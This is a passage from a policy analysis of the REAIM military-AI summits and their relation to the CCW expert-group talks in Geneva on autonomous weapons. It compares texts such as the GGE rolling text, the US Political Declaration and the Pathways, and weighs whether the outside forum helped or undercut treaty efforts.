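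The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots saw it as the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are defensible, because the GGE is now allowed to draft an instrument, which its previous mandate did not clearly permit, but the two-tier approach could still end up in a political declaration.

### REAIM's texts beside the two tiers

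None of the three REAIM texts prohibits a class of weapons or creates a binding duty. The Netherlands supported the two-tier approach in Geneva, and South Korea co-sponsored the 2023 draft articles, which combined prohibitions with other regulatory measures. But both hosts wanted to leave rules such as a list of banned weapons to the CCW.

The 2023 Call to Action does not mention autonomous weapons, so it added nothing on them to the GGE's 2019 principles. What it did add was a broader subject. Russia had consented to the principles but did not consent to the Call to Action.

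The 2024 Blueprint comes closer to the GGE's language. It calls for measures on human judgement and control in almost the same words as the rolling text, but it does not list the rolling text's limits on targets, area or time.

The Pathways of 2026 most resembles the second tier. Like the December 2025 rolling text, it recommends legal reviews of weapons, testing, training and a process for investigating incidents. But it leaves a gap in how armies use the weapon, because an army could follow every recommendation without limiting where or how long the munition flies. The Global Commission's 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, could not oblige armies to set those limits either, since the commission only advises governments.

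The GGE's report is not binding either, and in September France reminded the other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. For now, governments are no more legally bound by the GGE's second tier than by the Pathways, except where existing law already requires them to act. However, the GGE's elements could become a protocol.

| Text | Would it forbid the munition? | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves open |
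|---|---|---|---|
| GGE principles, 2019 | Only where existing law does | People stay responsible for its use | How much control they need |
| GGE report, 2023 | Only if no lawful use is possible | "Control" | Whether anyone must be able to recall it |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | If its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Limits on area, time and targets; deactivation; use against "military objects" | How much control suits the context |
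| GGE report, 2026 | Only where existing law does, on Türkiye's reading | Control and human judgement; legal review | Whether authorising a profile in advance is enough |
| ICRC proposal, 2026 | Always | Use of other autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature | Deaths inside a targeted vehicle |
| Call to Action, 2023 | No | Human oversight | Any rule specific to weapons |
| Blueprint, 2024 | No | Appropriate human involvement | What is appropriate |
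| Pathways, 2026 | No | Legal review, testing, training, investigation | Whether anyone must approve the strike |

Legal review is the most concrete safeguard that the Pathways shares with the GGE's 2026 report. A military lawyer would probably approve the munition on conditions, such as that the army use it only where no civilians are present and switch it off when enemy troops begin to surrender. The Pathways leaves those conditions to the army, while the December 2025 rolling text included some of them. The ICRC's proposal would require the lawyer to reject the munition because its target profile is of a person.

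## Did a forum outside the UN help or undercut the Geneva talks?

Critics say REAIM harmed the CCW talks in Geneva because it drew attention away from a treaty, gave the treaty's opponents a weaker text to support instead, damaged trust between governments, and spread their effort over too many forums. Much of their evidence shows only that the summits produced weak texts or were badly run. To show that the summits harmed the talks, critics also need some reason to think the GGE would have done better without them.

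### Attention

Stop Killer Robots made the complaint about attention most clearly in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), published shortly before the Seoul summit. The campaign argued that states "should not get distracted" by initiatives that do not deal seriously with how armies already use AI. It wanted them to spend that autumn working for a General Assembly resolution that would mandate treaty negotiations. It also objected to the summit's exhibition, which gave a platform to companies with an interest in selling more military AI.

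Some campaigners themselves wanted to take the issue outside Geneva. After the GGE's May 2023 session, one published a report titled *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (Acheson, 2023). Two years later, Stop Killer Robots (2025) thanked governments whose regional meetings had moved the issue out of the CCW and "into the broader international arena where it belongs". At one such meeting, held in Costa Rica a week after the first REAIM summit, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty, whereas the summit had produced a call for dialogue. By the third summit, the campaign was describing REAIM as "an opportunity" for governments to take stock, although it still thought unenforceable guidelines were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

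The Geneva talks were stuck before the first REAIM summit could distract from them. Before REAIM began, the parties adopted a mandate that mainly carried over the previous one, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Varella (2023) recalled in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* that Russia prevented substantive discussion in the GGE's first session of 2022 by insisting that it meet informally. Stop Killer Robots itself called the CCW "deadlocked" in its statement on the first summit.

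The Red Cross thought the summit might help. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), a statement to the GGE that March, lists the summit among several signs of growing attention to these weapons. After the May session, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) said that events such as REAIM had "demonstrated the appetite for political action" and urged states to start negotiating a treaty. The Red Cross wants stricter rules than most governments do, so it had no obvious reason to praise a rival to a treaty. But organisations urging governments to act tend to see any large meeting as a sign of momentum.

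Support for a treaty is a better test of whether REAIM undercut the Geneva talks, and it did not fall. Stop Killer Robots counted over 80 states in favour of treaty negotiations in February 2023, and nearly 100 spoke for them at the Review Conference in November 2026. The two counts may use different criteria, and nothing suggests that REAIM caused the increase. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that the summits distracted governments from a treaty.

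### The US Political Declaration as a substitute

The text that campaigners most often call a substitute for a treaty is the United States' Political Declaration, which REAIM's organisers did not write. The United States presented it on the last day of the summit in The Hague. The first version had twelve sets of best practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures.

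An army that followed the Declaration would review the legality of the loitering munition discussed earlier, test it rigorously and have senior officials oversee it. It would train the munition's users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The army would also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate the munition if it behaved unexpectedly. But the Declaration does not prohibit any weapon, and the army could follow it without limiting where the munition flies or whom it targets.

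In Geneva, the United States and five allies had already gone further than the Declaration by proposing that the CCW recognise that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. Stop Killer Robots therefore called the Declaration "a significant step backwards" in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), and one of its officials saw it as "an attempt to radically undermine global effort towards establishing a new Treaty". In Gizmodo's *Now is not the time for countries to tinker* (2023), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch noted that the United States was presenting the text as an "interim step" after opposing new law for a decade.

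The Americans did not drop the Geneva proposal, however. The six governments brought a revised version to the GGE in March, according to Article 36's *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023), and UNODA lists Poland among the sponsors of the final revision. The United States told the UN secretary-general in 2024 that these draft articles would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or spread terror among them, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible.

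The Declaration omitted prohibitions that the United States had accepted elsewhere, but they would have changed little. Attacking civilians and causing them excessive harm are already illegal, and the sponsors presented the articles as clarifying existing law.

| Text | Where its sponsors presented it | Support | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft articles | GGE, spring 2023 | Seven sponsors | Three kinds of design, on the basis of existing law |
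| Political Declaration | REAIM summit, February 2023 | 51 states by January 2024 | None |
| Call to Action | REAIM summit, February 2023 | 57 states | None |

The US State Department (2023) defended the Declaration two weeks after the summit, in written answers to the news site Breaking Defense. It called the text "complementary to, but independent of" the GGE's work, because the Declaration covers military AI in general. It also opposed treaty negotiations, but on the separate ground that governments still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. It said a negotiation begun on that basis was "likely to fail", and advised governments that wanted a treaty to support the joint proposal in the GGE as an intermediate step.

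According to *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023), Canada similarly argued at the GGE's March session that voluntary guidelines did not rule out a treaty, which could follow once states agreed on definitions. Acheson replied that some states had deliberately prolonged the argument over definitions to prevent a treaty. If so, voluntary guidelines would never lead to one. This disagreement is about the sponsors' intentions, which cannot be determined from the wording of a declaration.

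In the accounts of these meetings, no government cites REAIM or the Declaration as a reason not to negotiate. Four days after announcing the Declaration, the United States did not mention it at an online consultation of the GGE, which surprised Varella. It proposed that the group discuss prohibitions and regulations separately, to accommodate the two-tier approach. In March, according to Acheson, opponents of a treaty argued that existing law was enough or that autonomy would help armies obey it.

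This evidence is limited because both accounts are summaries by critics of these governments, and a government that privately preferred a weaker text might not admit it. Some officials whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed confidentially in 2025 warned that states sometimes treat political declarations as endpoints. But the warning was general, and Blanchard and Goussac do not report that any government used the American text this way.

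Governments' later actions suggest that most did not treat the outside forum as a substitute for the Geneva talks. *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024) reports that all EU members had joined the Declaration by January 2024. They included Austria, which was leading the push for a treaty at the General Assembly. Twelve EU members that had endorsed REAIM's Call to Action were also among the 39 parties behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which treated the rolling text as ready for negotiations. One of the twelve was Spain, which hosted the third REAIM summit five months later.

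The United States is a more plausible case of a state using the Declaration to avoid a treaty, but it opposed a treaty before the Declaration existed. In 2021 it recommended a non-binding code of conduct to the GGE. By the summer of 2026 it had suspended its work on the Declaration, according to Just Security, and that November it still opposed a mandate to negotiate. If Washington had relied on the Declaration to refuse a treaty, suspending that work should have made refusal harder.

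It is less clear how far REAIM shares responsibility for the Declaration. Javadi and Onderco write that the announcement surprised the organisers, and that the Call to Action apparently left out the Declaration to keep the endorsement of states such as China. But the summit gave the Declaration an audience, and REAIM's own texts later used some of the Declaration's language. For example, the "without prejudice" reservation in the Seoul Blueprint repeats the Declaration's wording exactly.

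### Trust between governments

REAIM's organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) submitted a working paper to the UN exchanges on military AI in which it called the summits "of destructive nature". It said they replaced real talks between governments with standards that a narrow circle would write and impose on everyone else. It asked who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is "responsible". Russia wanted the GGE to continue its work on military AI under a new mandate after 2026.

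The question about who decides is fair, and none of REAIM's texts answers it. But exclusion from the summits does not explain Russia's conduct in Geneva. Russia was obstructing the GGE before REAIM existed, and it also voted against General Assembly resolutions on which every UN member could vote. In the same paper, it called discussion of prohibitions premature until states agree on terms, and rejected "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective. An invitation to The Hague would probably not have changed either position. Russia also joined the consensus on the GGE's report in September 2026 despite its resentment of REAIM.

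Some representatives of other governments told Boulanin, who attended the 2023 summit, that a small and mainly Western group had drafted the Call to Action and circulated it too late for them to study properly. Their frustration grew because they had to opt out if they didn't want to endorse it. Javadi and Onderco report that Iran complained about its exclusion.

Blanchard and Goussac's interviews suggest that the distrust lasted. Officials from a number of states were sceptical, some deeply, about developing norms outside the UN, and usually cited REAIM as an example. Some said their governments had stayed out of certain initiatives to avoid helping to replace the UN.

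That is a serious problem for REAIM, but these governments acted on their preference for the UN in the CCW and the General Assembly. Brazil, the clearest example, rejected the Call to Action in February 2023, and its ambassador then tried to get an ambitious report through the GGE in May. That month, Germany (2023) prepared a statement for 52 states asking for further work in the GGE and "tangible outcomes". The United States was among them, along with treaty supporters such as Panama and the Philippines, so the summit had evidently not prevented them from working together.

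South Korea responded to some of the criticism by holding regional consultations before the Seoul summit and sharing the hosting with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. These changes brought in few extra endorsements, and support then fell sharply at the A Coruña summit. Better consultation dealt with the complaint about drafting, but it could not satisfy governments that objected to any forum outside the UN.

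### Austria's resolutions and the number of forums

The last complaint is that governments now discuss closely related questions in too many places. In its 2024 submission, the United States warned that efforts outside the GGE might cause "fragmentation and divergent approaches" if they left out interested states or did not work by consensus. The same submission promoted the US Declaration, whose negotiations had neither included all interested states nor worked by consensus. Russia made much the same complaint about REAIM two years later.

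Austria challenged the CCW's role more directly than REAIM did. Its General Assembly resolutions cover the same weapons as the GGE's talks, but in the Assembly every UN member can take part and no single state has a veto. States had already used the Assembly to draft a treaty banning nuclear weapons over the objections of the countries that have them. According to Boulanin, some governments had warned for years that they would take the issue of autonomous weapons to another forum if the GGE kept disappointing them. In 2023 they took it to the General Assembly.

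The first resolution asked only for a report, but the CCW's defenders worried that negotiations would move to another forum. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted for it on condition that it named the GGE as the main forum. Australia opposed any parallel process for negotiating binding rules, according to an overview by Stop Killer Robots (2024). In its reply to the resolution, Russia defended the CCW as the best format.

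Austria moved cautiously after that. Its 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, to be held "in full complementarity with" the GGE. The one adopted in December 2025 called on the CCW's parties to finish their elements and did not create a new process. Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees described this restraint as deliberate. Treaty supporters wanted to keep the mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum involved, though many also valued the New York consultations as a way to put pressure on the Geneva talks.

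REAIM could not exert the same pressure. In a February 2025 essay, four SIPRI researchers pointed out that it has no authority to make law. A government blocking the GGE might worry that the General Assembly would vote to negotiate without it, but had no reason to fear that the REAIM summit in A Coruña would produce a treaty.

According to the essay, additional forums provide alternatives if the CCW fails, but they may also duplicate work or produce incompatible results, and all of them take staff and money. Just Security gave a more negative assessment in 2026, describing the efforts as overlapping yet dispersed and warning of process fatigue, since even large states struggle to follow all the UN's working groups.

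REAIM's share of this burden is easy to exaggerate. Its three summits lasted six days in total, whereas the GGE met for ten days in 2023 alone. Preparing the summits took longer, and a small foreign ministry may have sent the same official to both forums. But there is no sign that REAIM caused the GGE to lose meeting days or governments to stop attending it.

Blanchard and Goussac identify almost the opposite problem, that governments kept the two debates too far apart. Officials were so anxious to avoid duplication that they gave little thought to how one forum might help another. Yet the central question in both debates is whether anyone has really exercised judgement about the use of force, so states could have compared answers but mostly did not.

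Some treaty supporters wanted to keep the subjects separate because they feared that moving autonomous weapons into a general discussion of military AI would mean admitting that the CCW had failed, and would end the hope of a binding agreement. REAIM's promise not to prejudge the Geneva talks protected them from this, but it also gave delegates less reason to share ideas between the two forums.

### What REAIM may have contributed

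The summits gave military AI a level of political attention that expert meetings rarely get. Ministers attended, and officials heard from engineers and companies that seldom take part in the GGE. Blanchard and Goussac credit REAIM and similar initiatives with making policymakers more aware of military AI, including autonomous weapons, though they consider the resulting texts too general to change what states do. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM), is the most substantial attempt to turn the summits' expertise into advice. Campaigners would object that companies came partly to sell, and some participants in The Hague thought the product displays made military AI seem more legitimate.

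REAIM may also have helped the GGE by taking up subjects that would have slowed the group down. Some people have argued that decision-support systems fall within the GGE's mandate because they raise similar concerns. The SIPRI essay warns that adding them could reopen the question of which systems the group covers and take it "back to square one". REAIM gave governments worried about such software another place to raise it. This benefit is plausible but would be difficult to prove, because it depends on whether the GGE would otherwise have had that argument.

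The evidence that REAIM influenced the GGE's drafts is thin. When In den Bosch explained the rolling text's origins in 2026, he called it a synthesis of states' proposals and positions and the group's own earlier work, according to the United Nations transcript. He did not mention the summits. But his account would not show whether a delegate had heard an idea at REAIM and then proposed it in Geneva.

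Blanchard and Goussac find more language about AI in the GGE, including references to algorithmic bias, but they do not trace it to REAIM. Similar terms have older sources. For example, reliability and traceability, which appear in Damico's draft, had been US Defense Department principles since 2020. The Global Commission's report came out in September 2025, after the rolling text was already well advanced.

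Ideas may instead have passed from Geneva to REAIM. The rolling text called for "context-appropriate" human control fifteen months before the Pathways recommended something similar. But both could have drawn on American policy, which already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and explained that the right level depends on the context.
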